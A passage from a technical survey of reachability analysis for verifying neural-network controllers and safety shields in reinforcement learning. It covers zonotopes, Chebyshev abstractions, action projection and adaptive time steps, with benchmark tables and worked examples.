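The labels matter when a controller holds its output over several simulation steps. Suppose $x_1 = -x_0 + u$ and $x_2 = -x_1 + u$, with $x_0$ and $u$ both between −1 and 1. Since $u$ is the same in both steps, $x_2$ equals $x_0$ and stays between −1 and 1. The program computes this range exactly with labels, but without them it gets −2 to 2 for $x_1$ and then −3 to 3 for $x_2$. Labels therefore let the program simulate with very short steps and still account for the control staying constant between its once-a-second updates.

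They tested symbolic zonotopes on discrete-time versions of problems from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs:

| System | Time simulated | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 20 s in 20,000 steps | verified | 1.5 s |
| Unicycle | 10 s in 10,000 steps | verified | 21.4 s |
| Cruise control | 5 s in 5,000 steps | verified | 0.44 s |
| Double pendulum | up to 1 s in steps of 0.001 s | violation proved | 2.1 s |
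| Double pendulum, larger start and other limits | 1 s in 20 steps | no verdict | not given |

An outer set can prove a violation if it lies entirely outside the permitted range, because every real state is then outside that range too. In the last row, the accumulated error was too large for the outer set to prove either safety or a violation.

The labels helped solve this last problem because each generator of the final set still carries the label of the starting variable it came from. The program can therefore identify which variable contributes most to the apparent violation and split the starting set in that direction. It verified the double pendulum after 19 splits, which took 5.12 seconds in total. The system was safe, so rejecting it based on the undivided set would have been overly conservative.

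Choosing the right splits saves a lot of work. In a test on a network that models a robot arm, the program proved one of the limits with eight splits, one more than the minimum. Fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 366,000 ways to make eight splits would have been enough.

Trapiello and colleagues also showed that polynotopes can follow the curved output sets of networks with up to four hidden layers of 100 units, in 0.2 to 3.3 seconds. They tested these networks without a system to control.

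### Chebyshev polynomials for smooth controllers

A program that replaces a sigmoid with a polynomial can use the Taylor polynomial, which matches the function as closely as possible at one point. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show that using the Taylor polynomial limits how wide a set can be.

The sigmoid is $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. It is smooth for all real numbers, but it becomes infinite at the complex number $x = i\pi$, because $e^{-i\pi} = -1$. The Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only up to a distance of π. If the set is wider than that, adding more terms makes the error worse. A Chebyshev interpolant instead matches the function at several points spread over the whole interval, with more of them near the ends. Its error keeps shrinking as the degree rises, however wide the interval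 is. For inputs from −4 to 4, the largest errors are:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

Since the sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.82 leaves almost no information. The limit is tighter for a steeper sigmoid and tightest for sets centred on the point where the sigmoid switches from low to high.

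Xie and Alanwar compared two versions of their program that differed only in the polynomial they used, Taylor or Chebyshev. They first tested two oscillators without neural networks. One has a fraction in its damping term, and the other uses a sigmoid to switch smoothly between two levels of damping. Both had to stay within a limit for 100 steps and end near zero. From a moderate starting set, both versions of the program proved this. From a larger one, the Taylor version could no longer bound the state at step 17 for the first oscillator and at step 21 for the second, while the Chebyshev version proved both systems safe. On a pendulum with a tight limit, neither version proved the system safe or unsafe.

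Splitting the starting set also makes the Taylor version work. On the first oscillator, one split was enough for a starting set close in size to the largest that the Chebyshev version could handle, though the computation took twice as long.

With neural network controllers, the new polynomials made no difference on the published problems. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions both verified TORA with two smooth controllers, as well as the cruise control and B1 problems, and their computed sets agreed to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged TORA's starting set. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version kept its bounds for starting sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a hyperbolic tangent controller, the figures were 108 and 181.

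Most of that extra range doesn't help with the published safety rule, which keeps every variable between −2 and 2. At that limit, both versions fail at about the same starting width, because the true states nearly reach the limit themselves. The Chebyshev version can handle wider starting sets than the other only when the limit is about 4 or more. Xie and Alanwar also found no gain for ReLU controllers.

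The wrapping effect often stops both versions on the wider sets, because the program puts part of the set in a new box at every step. For the oscillator with the sigmoid, the computed sets exploded once the box was about 1 wide, although the true sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. Xie and Alanwar propose replacing the box with Lohner's QR frame from 1988.

### Where programs still reach no verdict

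ARCH-COMP has a separate category for systems with neural network controllers. In 2024, five programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach and NNV) were tested on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better verification results than in 2023 and speed-ups of up to ten times, for example for JuliaReach and NNV on TORA. The newest edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), again has 12 benchmarks, with four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach).

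Success on a benchmark can depend heavily on the size of its starting set. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) took the competition's single pendulum, whose controller has two layers of 25 ReLU units, and computed its reachable sets over one second. They used the published range of starting angles, 0.2 radians wide, and then a range of 1 radian. The starting velocities covered equally wide ranges in both cases. They compared their own program with the four that had entered the category in 2022 and 2023:

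| Program | Published width | Five times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 0.5 s | bounds diverged |
| JuliaReach | under 1 s | bounds diverged |
| POLAR | 0.2 s | stopped after 7 of 20 steps |
| NNV | 2,086 s | bounds diverged after more than 7,200 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 312 s | 2,377 s |

Siefert and colleagues used the same settings for both starting sets and could not find other settings that prevented the failure. Dividing the larger set into 160 pieces stopped NNV's bounds from diverging, but a system with more variables may need many more pieces.

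A *hybrid zonotope* is a constrained zonotope in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. Each such factor can encode which side of zero a ReLU unit's input is on, so a formula with $k$ of them can represent up to $2^k$ convex pieces without listing each one. Siefert and colleagues use this to store the controller exactly, as a set of state-control pairs, and they store the pendulum as a set of triples of state, control and next state. Intersecting the two sets leaves only the triples in which the control is the network's output for that state, which preserves the link between state and control.

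Building these sets and moving them through all 20 steps took 8 seconds. But the formulas grow with every step, so the program replaced them with simpler enclosures every three steps. Replacing them took more than 96 per cent of the 40 minutes.

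## Reachable sets that keep the action as a variable, 2020 to 2026

Many shields check only the action the controller proposes. The drone shield by Hadjiloizou and colleagues, for instance, computes a reachable set for that one action. If the set touches a wall, the shield has no information about the other actions. A single computation can provide more information by covering every available action and recording where each one leads.

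### One set for all actions

Suppose a robot drives towards a row of posts and chooses how far to steer left or right. When it reaches the row, its sideways position in metres is $\alpha + 0.1\beta$, where the action $\alpha$ and the disturbance $\beta$ both lie between −1 and 1. One post occupies the positions from 0.5 to 0.7.

If the program merges the robot's possible positions under all actions into one set, that set runs from −1.1 to 1.1 metres and includes the post, so a check that uses it has to refuse every action. If the program keeps $\alpha$ as a variable, it can calculate that the robot may hit the post only when $\alpha$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, so the other 80 per cent of the actions pass.

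This works only if each factor represents the same quantity throughout the computation. In 2019, Kochdumper and colleagues examined which set representations preserve the link between starting states and reachable states. The interval from −1 to 3 can be stored as all weighted averages of its two ends, which gives the number 2 the weights ¼ and ¾. The map $2x^2$ turns the interval into the range from 0 to 18, where the same weights give 13.5 instead of the correct result, 8. A shield that relied on these weights could therefore be unsound.

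Zonotopes, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes keep the link to the start or action through all the operations in the comparison. Star sets lose it when the program squares the set. Inserting the values for one start or action into a suitable set takes work proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ variables, while repeating the reachability analysis takes work proportional to $n^5$. In one test, a program had to find the largest part of a starting set from which a two-variable system would stay within a limit. This took 0.13 seconds by inserting values into the stored formula and 172 seconds by repeated analysis.

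### Choosing among simplified plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets a learning agent choose plans instead of direct control inputs. A plan is a simple formula for the robot's position over time. The robot's current speed fixes some of the formula's parameters, and the agent chooses the others, such as the peak speed. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, which is the failsafe manoeuvre.

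Before the robot starts, the program computes zonotopes that contain the positions for all plans. It also computes a second collection of sets for the tracking error, which is the difference between the plan and what the real robot does. Adding the two gives a set for each short time interval:

$$\{\, c + G_1\alpha + G_2\beta \,\}$$

The factors $\alpha$ stand for the plan's parameters, and $\beta$ covers everything the agent does not choose. During operation, the program substitutes the proposed plan's values for $\alpha$. It also enlarges the obstacle by the generators in $G_2$. The plan is safe in that interval if the point $c + G_1\alpha$ lies outside the enlarged obstacle.

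If the proposed plan fails, the program samples other plans, sorts them by distance from the proposed one, and takes the nearest that passes. If none passes, the robot continues its previous plan, including the stop at the end.

Shao and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car that had to drive 500 metres past obstacles and on a drone in a 100-metre tunnel full of boxes. They ran each method 500 times per task:

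| Method | Car reached goal | Car collided | Drone reached goal | Drone collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, continuous choice of plans | 100% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Safeguard, fixed list of plans | 88.0% | 0% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Learning without a safeguard | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Earlier planner, tuned by hand | 90.2% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |

The remaining runs ended in a safe stop. The fixed list often contained no plan that would get the robot past an obstacle, even when a plan between two entries would have worked. With the continuous choice, planning took an average of 0.058 seconds for the car, against a limit of 2 seconds, and 0.22 seconds for the drone, against a limit of 1 second.

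Sampling can still miss safe plans. If only 1 per cent of the plans are safe, 100 random samples will include no safe plan about 37 per cent of the time, and the robot will brake unnecessarily.

The safety guarantee also depends on how well the program bounds the tracking error. Shao and colleagues found reachability tools too conservative for this, so they simulated the extreme combinations of starting states and plan parameters and enclosed the results in boxes. They proved that these extremes are the worst case for a simplified actuator in one dimension, and assumed the same holds for the whole robot.

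### Adding the action to the state

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, apply the idea directly to the nonlinear system. They add the control input $u$ to the state and give it a rate of change of zero:

$$\dot x = f(x, u, w), \qquad \dot u = 0$$

The starting set pairs the current state $x_0$ with every allowed input. The program then computes a polynomial zonotope with Althoff's 2013 method, which keeps the quadratic terms of the dynamics. The dependent factors $\alpha$ describe the input, and the independent factors $\beta$ cover disturbances and approximation errors.

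An obstacle with flat faces consists of the points $x$ that satisfy $a_l \cdot x \le d_l$ for every face $l$. To avoid it, the system has to be on the outer side of at least one face. Let $p(\alpha)$ be the part of the set that depends on the action, including the centre, and let $b_j$ be the independent generators. An action is safe if, for at least one face,

$$a_l \cdot p(\alpha) - \sum_j |a_l \cdot b_j| > d_l$$

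The sum is the worst-case effect of the disturbances and errors in the direction of that face. It is equivalent to pushing the face outward by that amount.

### An example with two inputs

The paper illustrates the method with this system, which starts at the origin and runs for one second:

$$\dot x_1 = 4 + 2x_2u_1 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = 1.7 + u_1u_2$$

The input $u_1$ is between −1 and 0, $u_2$ is between 0 and 2, and the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.01 in either direction. The program writes the inputs as $u_1 = -0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$ and $u_2 = 1 + \alpha_2$, and obtains the final set

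$$x_1 = 3.4 + 0.1\beta + 0.34\alpha_1 - 0.49\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 0.25\left(\alpha_2 + \alpha_1^2 + \alpha_1^2\alpha_2\right)$$

$$x_2 = 1.2 + 0.5\alpha_1 - 0.5\alpha_2 + 0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

The unsafe region contains the points where both $x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 8$ and $4x_1 + x_2 \ge 14$. Some actions lead to it, so a check of the merged set would reject every action.

To stay out of the region, the system can keep $x_1 + 4x_2$ below 8. Inserting the formulas and allowing for the worst $\beta$ gives

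$$0.25\alpha_1^2(1 + \alpha_2) + 1.51\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2.34\alpha_1 - 1.75\alpha_2 \le -0.3$$

Keeping $4x_1 + x_2$ below 14 gives a similar constraint, and an action needs to satisfy only one of the two.

Suppose the agent proposes $\alpha = (0.3, 0)$. The left side is then 0.72, and the action fails the other constraint as well. The nearest action that passes is about (0.01, 0.19), so the shield changes $u_1$ from −0.35 to −0.49 and $u_2$ from 1 to 1.19. (The paper prints the solution as (0.04, 0.2), which narrowly violates the constraint with its rounded coefficients.)

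This system is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can measure the excess conservatism. About 50 per cent of the actions are safe, and the polynomial constraints accept about 46 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the term $0.1\beta$. The disturbance can shift $x_1$ by only 0.01, and the rest of the term is approximation error, which the program bounds for all actions together. A separate analysis of a single action could use a smaller bound, so keeping the action as a variable adds some conservatism.

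### Finding the nearest safe action

A plan must avoid every obstacle in every time interval, but in each case it may pass on the outer side of any face. A car can go around a parked vehicle on the left or the right, for example, so the safe actions may form several separate regions. The program uses a 0-1 variable for each face to record which side the plan takes, and solves a *mixed-integer* optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. Such problems are NP-hard in general.

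The basic version holds the input constant over the whole planning period, which Kochdumper and colleagues consider very restrictive. In the example, letting the input change just once, halfway through, allows the system to reach more states than an input that varies as a quadratic function of time. This makes a safe plan more likely to exist, but it doubles the number of action variables.

The shape of a vehicle adds more factors. Suppose $\alpha_3$ describes a point on the car's body and a constraint has to hold for every value of it between −1 and 1:

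$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_1^2\alpha_3 \le 1.5$$

If the program treats the last two terms on the left as independent, together they can add 2, so the action must satisfy $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -0.5$. But the actual worst case is $\alpha_3 = 1$, which requires only $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_1^2 \le 0.5$. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, this allows $\alpha_2$ up to 0.5 instead of −0.5. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore eliminate the body's factors algebraically where they can.

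The program can save time during operation by computing the sets in advance for ranges of starting states and inserting the current state later. The number of ranges grows exponentially with the number of variables, but a car's position and heading need no subdivision because the car behaves the same way at any position and heading. The experiments used between 1 and 256 precomputed sets.

### Results for cars and drones

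A small racecar with a laser scanner had to drive past an obstacle to a goal. The learned controller crashed into the obstacle without the shield but reached the goal with it. The optimisation took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own processor, for plans covering 2 seconds.

The largest test used 2,000 recorded *traffic scenarios*, with reachable sets for the other vehicles based on traffic rules:

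| | Collisions | Goals reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| Shield | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| Shield with grouped constraints | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

The shield prevented every collision, and the car reached its goal in 18 more scenarios. At most 10 of these had ended in a collision without the shield, so the shield must also have helped in at least 8 where the unshielded car neither collided nor reached its goal. The shielded car neither collided nor reached its goal in 75 scenarios. Some of these failures may be due to excess conservatism, but the unshielded car had 83 such cases.

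Each plan covered only 0.8 seconds. The basic shield guarantees safety only for the planning period, so a designer who wants a permanent guarantee has to add a failsafe planner or require every plan to end in a safe stop.

A simulated drone moving in a vertical plane had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. The safe actions formed a single convex region, so the program needed no 0-or-1 variables and took 0.004 seconds per decision. An agent trained with the shield never broke the limits and learned the task in 400,000 steps. An agent trained with a penalty for violations instead needed 2 million steps and still entered the forbidden region after training.

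The comparison with Shao and colleagues used both shields to correct the same trained agent as it flew a drone through 100 tunnels. The 2021 shield, which finds replacement actions by sampling, changed the agent's chosen speed by 1.22 m/s on average. The newer shield, which uses optimisation, changed it by 1.13 m/s, about 7 per cent less. Each shield intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, so there is no evidence that the newer one accepted more of the agent's own actions.

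### Faster constraints, fewer safe actions

Polynomial constraints can take too long to solve while a car is driving. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that encloses each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope. This makes the constraints linear and much faster to solve. But the program then treats products such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ as independent quantities, which reintroduces the dependency problem.

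In the two-input example, the main constraint becomes

$$2.34\alpha_1 - 1.75\alpha_2 \le -2.31$$

and no action can satisfy the linear version of the other one. The share of actions that pass falls from 46 per cent to about 10, although the reachable set, the obstacle and the disturbance are the same as before.

The shield can avoid many of these refusals by first testing the proposed action against the polynomial constraints, which is quick because it only has to substitute numbers. It then needs the linear version only to find a replacement, where the loss of precision makes the correction larger. For the proposed action (0.3, 0), the linear program minimises the sum of the changes to the two factors and chooses about (−0.99, 0). That moves $u_1$ from −0.35 almost to its limit of −1, while the polynomial version moved it only to −0.49.

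*Constraint grouping* also exchanges safe actions for time. Reachable sets for neighbouring time intervals often hit the same obstacle and produce nearly identical constraints, such as

$$1.1\alpha_1 + 0.7\alpha_1\alpha_2 \le 0.3, \qquad 1.3\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2 \le 0.3$$

The program can replace both constraints with one that uses their average coefficients and subtracts the largest possible error, which gives $1.2\alpha_1 + 0.6\alpha_1\alpha_2 \le 0.1$. The action (0.2, 0) satisfies both original constraints but not the grouped one. In the traffic test, grouping reduced the solving time by about a fifth and the number of goals reached by one out of 1,925.

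Shorter time steps, smaller sets of actions and more changes of input per plan each reduce the conservatism but require more computation. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the conservatism can be made arbitrarily small.

### Effects on learning

An agent that trains with a shield might learn to work around the shield's refusals. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect shield need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. Such a shield replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The agent can then carry out every safe action and no unsafe ones, so the best result it can achieve is the best that safe actions allow.

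This argument no longer works when the shield is too conservative. Training cannot recover safe actions that the shield blocks, so performance suffers if the best policy needs those actions, but nothing is lost if it never uses them. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive safe set may hinder performance and recommend the most permissive shield available.

In their experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. A shield that simulated a backup manoeuvre before each action prevented all violations during training, and the agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded agents. These shields were approximate, so a shield does not have to be perfect to preserve performance. But the best actions in these tasks may have been well inside the safe set, where a somewhat conservative shield would not block them.

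The way a shield replaces actions can also slow learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe what they call *action aliasing*. When a shield moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, many different proposals lead to the same action and the same reward, so the agent can't tell which proposals were closer to being safe. A more conservative shield makes aliasing more common. In the two-input example, the shield would replace 54 per cent of all possible actions with polynomial constraints and 90 per cent with only the linear constraint. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction can help, often more than a constant one.

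Aliasing is most damaging for algorithms that directly calculate how a small change in the action would affect the reward. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that moving an action to the nearest safe one removes this information in the direction of the correction. With only one action variable, none of it remains and the agent can get stuck. In a pendulum test, 2 of 10 runs got stuck with this shield and 1 of 10 without any shield. On a drone, the shield worsened the average return from −157 to −333. Adding a penalty for corrections brought performance back to about the level without a shield.

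On a third task, controlling a battery and a heat pump, the same algorithm did better with the shield than without it, so replacing actions does not always hurt learning. Safeguarding increased the computing time for training, and on the pendulum the program took about five times as long as without a shield.

Walter and colleagues also note that set enclosures shrink the set of safe actions and that the symmetry of zonotopes can restrict it further. For example, if the safe actions form a triangle, a zonotope inside it covers at most two thirds of its area. Their experiments do not separate this loss from the effects of replacing actions.

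The canyon drone experiment is more direct evidence that rejecting actions reduces training. Hadjiloizou and colleagues made the agent skip its training step whenever the shield rejected its action. The agent could therefore learn from less than half as many decisions with the fixed disturbance bounds as with the learned ones.

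## Automatic choice of precision, 2021 to 2026

Every set computation described so far has settings that someone must choose, such as the length of the time step, the number of generators and whether to split the starting set. These settings don't affect soundness, but they can determine whether a safe action passes the check. With poor settings, a program may fail to verify a property that the exact reachable set satisfies (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021, *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*). *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) gives the need for expert tuning as probably the main reason practitioners rarely use reachability analysis.

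### Why shorter steps can enlarge the set

For a linear system, the algorithms that keep errors out of the dynamics can be made as accurate as the user likes by shortening the time steps. The usual programs for nonlinear systems cannot, and they introduce wrapping error in two ways. At every step they add a bound on the linearisation error, which shrinks as the steps get shorter. They also reduce the number of generators at every step, so shorter steps mean more of these order reductions.

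Suppose that over one second the linearisation error widens a set by 10 per cent divided by the number of steps, and that each order reduction widens it by another 0.1 per cent. With $k$ steps, the total surplus in per cent is

$$\frac{10}{k} + 0.1k$$

The surplus is 10.1 per cent with one step, 2 per cent with ten steps and 10.1 per cent with a hundred. If the safety limit leaves room for a surplus of 5 per cent, the check passes with 3 to 47 steps. If it leaves room for only 2.5 per cent, the check passes only with 5 to 20 steps.

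An expert who tested the first case might reasonably have chosen 40 steps, but with that setting the check would reject the safe action in the second case. Experts typically find settings by running the analysis many times on one problem. At run time, the starting state and obstacles are new for each check, and there is no time for trial runs.

### Choosing the settings during the run

The 2021 program by Wetzlinger and colleagues chooses its settings again at every step and needs only one run. It fixes an error allowance rather than the number of generators. It replaces as many generators as it can with a box, starting with those that are short or lie nearly along an axis, as long as a bound on the added distance is at most 0.05 per cent of the diagonal of the box around the set.

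To compute this bound, the program drops the coordinate with the largest absolute value from each boxed generator, adds up the absolute values of the others in each dimension, and doubles the length of the resulting vector. For the generators (0.4, 0.3), (0.2, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.2) from the earlier order-reduction example, the sum is (0.3, 0.3) and the bound is 0.85, which is larger than the true distance of 0.50. The allowance for that zonotope would be only 0.006, so the program would keep all five generators.

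The program also decides whether to evaluate the quadratic terms of the dynamics or include them in the error bound. It computes the error both ways and evaluates the terms only if doing so reduces the error by more than a tenth in at least one variable. The version with polynomial zonotopes always evaluates them.

The time step has to balance the two kinds of wrapping. The program predicts the set's radius $r$ after several short steps with the rule

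$$r_{j+1} = (1 + 2\zeta)(s\,r_j + e)$$

where $\zeta$ is the allowance for order reduction, $s$ is the average stretching per step and $e$ is the size of the linearisation error. It computes $e$ for one trial length and extrapolates to shorter ones. It then considers steps that are each 10 per cent shorter than the last, until the predicted final radius starts to rise. On a model of a jet engine, it began with a trial length of 0.0226 seconds and settled on 0.0071.

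These predictions are rough. For example, $s$ comes from the change in volume, so a system that doubles one direction and halves another counts as not stretching. A bad prediction can make the set looser but not unsound, because the program still computes a valid error bound for the step it chooses.

One test was a model of an algal bloom whose state moves almost in a straight line, turns sharply after about 11 seconds and then moves almost straight again. The program took its shortest steps and kept the most generators at the turn, and stopped evaluating the quadratic terms soon afterwards. Another test was a seven-variable model of enzyme activity. The researchers compared their results with those of programs that experts had tuned for a competition:

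| Program | Algal bloom, time | Final volume | Enzymes, time | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, linearisation | 7.0 s | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 8.9 s | 0.045 |
| Automatic, polynomial zonotopes | 6.5 s | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 19 s | 0.025 |
| CORA, tuned by hand | 16 s | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 s | 0.040 |
| Flow\*, tuned by hand | 4.1 s | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.3 s | 0.060 |
| JuliaReach, tuned by hand | 1.5 s | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 s | 0.017 |

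The automatic versions came close to the best speed and tightness without any tuning. The times for the other programs exclude the trial runs the experts needed. Across nine further systems, the longest step in a run was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the shortest, so any fixed step would have been too long or too short for part of the run.

### Precision only near the unsafe region

The 2021 program is designed to make the whole reachable set tight, but a safety check needs a tight set only near unsafe states. Suppose the set is near an unsafe state for one second out of 20 and needs steps of 0.001 seconds there, while steps of 0.1 seconds are enough for the rest. A program with a fixed step needs 20,000 steps, but one that can change its step needs only about 1,190.

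Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, do this for linear systems:

1. The user sets a shortest and a longest step, with each allowed length twice the one before. For every length, the program computes in advance how the system moves and a set that covers the first interval of that length.
2. Starting with the longest step, the program computes how far the reachable set for the next interval extends towards each face of the safe region, using support functions.
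3. If the set stays inside, the program accepts the step. Otherwise it halves the step and tries the same interval again.
4. After four steps without a halving, it doubles the step.
5. If even the shortest step fails, it stops without a verdict.

Bjørn and colleagues' program never has to go back more than one step. Wetzlinger and colleagues' refinement loop with inner and outer bounds, by contrast, computes new sets with a smaller error bound whenever it can't reach a verdict. Bjørn and colleagues also prove that their program fails only if a program that used the shortest step throughout would fail too. An early long step leaves no extra surplus, because the program computes the inputs' effect over a long step from their effects over short ones.

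It builds the covering sets in a similar way. To cover an interval of length $2\delta$, it encloses the set for $\delta$ together with the same set moved forward by $\delta$. On a model of heat flow, this worked with steps of up to 1.024. When the researchers computed each covering set from scratch, the check failed halfway through the run even with steps of at most 0.002.

They compared the program with two that use fixed steps, the support-function algorithm and the decomposition method of Bogomolov and colleagues. The table gives the time of whichever was faster:

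| System | Variables | Steps, fixed | Steps, adaptive | Time, fixed | Time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 8 | 20,000 | 2,503 | 0.065 s | 0.018 s |
| Building | 48 | 10,000 | 239 | 0.15 s | 0.009 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 66,667 | 81 | 5.7 s | 0.04 s |
| Heat flow | 200 | 20,000 | 28 | 4.7 s | 0.18 s |
| Space station | 270 | 33,334 | 1,042 | 2.9 s | 0.33 s |
| Vibrating beam | 384 | 400,000 | 12,501 | 343 s | 4.4 s |
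| Electrical circuit | 578 | 50,000 | 971 | 123 s | 2.6 s |

Changing the step during the run explains only part of these savings. For the motor, the space station and the beam, the number of steps almost exactly equals the time span divided by the longest step allowed, so the program hardly ever used a shorter one. Their savings must come mainly from the covering sets, which make long steps accurate enough. The building and the circuit are better evidence that adapting the step helps. The building's reachable set comes closest to its limit early on, and the step then grows to 512 times its shortest length.

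The user still has to supply the shortest step, and for these tests the researchers took it from an earlier evaluation of the fixed-step programs. They did not compare their program with others that adapt the step. Each result also holds for only one safety rule, so a run-time check would have to repeat the analysis whenever an obstacle moved, although it could reuse the matrices that describe the system's motion.

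### Boxing or absorbing generators

Another choice is how to shorten the list of generators. Girard's method encloses the surplus generators in a box. A method by Joseph Scott and colleagues *absorbs* them instead, writing each surplus generator as a combination of some of the kept ones and lengthening those enough to cover it.

Suppose a program keeps the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) and removes (0.1, 0.1), and the next step turns the set by 45 degrees. Absorbing the small generator changes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), which adds no surplus. Boxing replaces the small generator with (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). After the turn, the small generator would have extended the set by 0.14 vertically and not horizontally, but the box extends it by 0.14 in both directions.

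Like Moore's moving frame, absorption fails when the kept generators become nearly parallel, because the program then has to lengthen them a lot.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, choose between the two methods separately for each generator. Let $M$ be the matrix of the next step, $G^*$ the matrix of kept generators that can absorb others, and $v$ the amounts of them that make up the generator $g$. The program absorbs $g$ if

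$$\big\lVert\, |M|\,|g|\, \big\rVert_1 \;>\; \big\lVert\, |MG^*|\,|v|\, \big\rVert_1$$

and otherwise boxes it. The bars around a matrix or vector mean that the program takes the absolute value of every entry, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds the entries up. The left side is the size of the boxed generator after the next step, and the right side is its size after absorption. In the example they are 0.28 and 0.14. The rule thus judges a reduction by what the dynamics will do to it, although it looks only one step ahead.

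Krsmanović and colleagues then measured the sets at the end of complete runs. They ran each method on eleven nonlinear test cases with limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 generators per variable, for 44 runs per method. RAZeR completed all 44 and Girard's method 43, but Scott's absorption method completed only 9 because its sets exploded in the other 35. Repeated boxing causes wrapping, but an occasional box helps because the kept generators gradually lean towards each other as the system moves, and the box restores the right angles.

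These are the final widths of one variable in two of the test cases:

| Generators per variable | Enzymes, boxing | Enzymes, RAZeR | Rössler, boxing | Rössler, RAZeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 24.8 | 8.63 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.183 | 7.93 | 5.55 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 4.53 | 4.10 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 3.59 | 3.56 |

On the enzyme model, RAZeR with 10 generators per variable was as tight as boxing with 20. RAZeR matched or beat the best of four existing methods in 82 per cent of cases and took about 10 per cent longer on average. It was looser on the jet engine and on a chemical reaction model, where the researchers suspect it predicted the next step badly. Controllers that planned up to five steps ahead often did no better than RAZeR and took far longer.

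Predicting one step ahead doesn't always give the tightest result. A simpler variant skips the prediction and absorbs a generator whenever this adds less than a tenth of the generator's own size. With three generators per variable, its final width on the enzyme model was 0.32, compared with 1.35 for the main version.

### What each kind of precision costs

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps. Doubling the number of generators roughly doubles the work of a linear step and quadruples that of a quadratic map, which multiplies generators in pairs. In practice, adding generators may increase the running time much less. On the enzyme model, boxing took 38 seconds with 3 generators per variable and 43 seconds with 20, and the final set was 28 times narrower with 20.

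Keeping higher powers of the dynamics takes more computation. With ten variables, each equation has up to 55 quadratic terms and 220 cubic ones, and the cubic terms may not help. The 2021 program stops at quadratic terms because ordinary zonotopes enclose cubic maps very loosely, and polynomial zonotopes would need more order reduction for the extra terms.

Splitting the starting set usually takes the most computation. Halving it in each of $d$ variables gives $2^d$ sets, and the program has to follow all of them to the end. With six variables that makes 64 sets, which take as much work as following one set with steps 64 times as short. Cutting each variable's range into $w$ pieces gives $w^d$ sets, while halving the set in only one variable doubles the work. A program can avoid much of this extra work by splitting only when it has to, as the 2008 linearisation method by Althoff and colleagues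 does.

### What shorter steps cannot remove

If splitting costs so much, a program should use it only for surplus that it can't remove more cheaply. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, show which part of the linearisation error this is. For a set of diameter $D$ and a step of length $\Delta t$, the error per step has the form

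$$\Delta t\,\big[\,O(\Delta t^{\,p}) + O(D^{\,q})\,\big]$$

where $p$ and $q$ depend on the method and the system. Over a fixed time, the number of steps is proportional to $1/\Delta t$, which cancels the factor in front. The first term then vanishes as the steps get shorter, but the second remains, because it depends only on the size of the set.

This remainder is why splitting the computed set could stop it from growing in the earlier example $\dot x = -x - x^3$, but even very small time steps could not.

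For linear systems the second term is zero. The error from trajectories curving between samples shrinks to zero as the time steps get shorter, and the error from truncating the matrix exponential series does the same as the program adds terms. The surplus from order reduction disappears only if the program keeps every generator, and shorter steps alone increase it.

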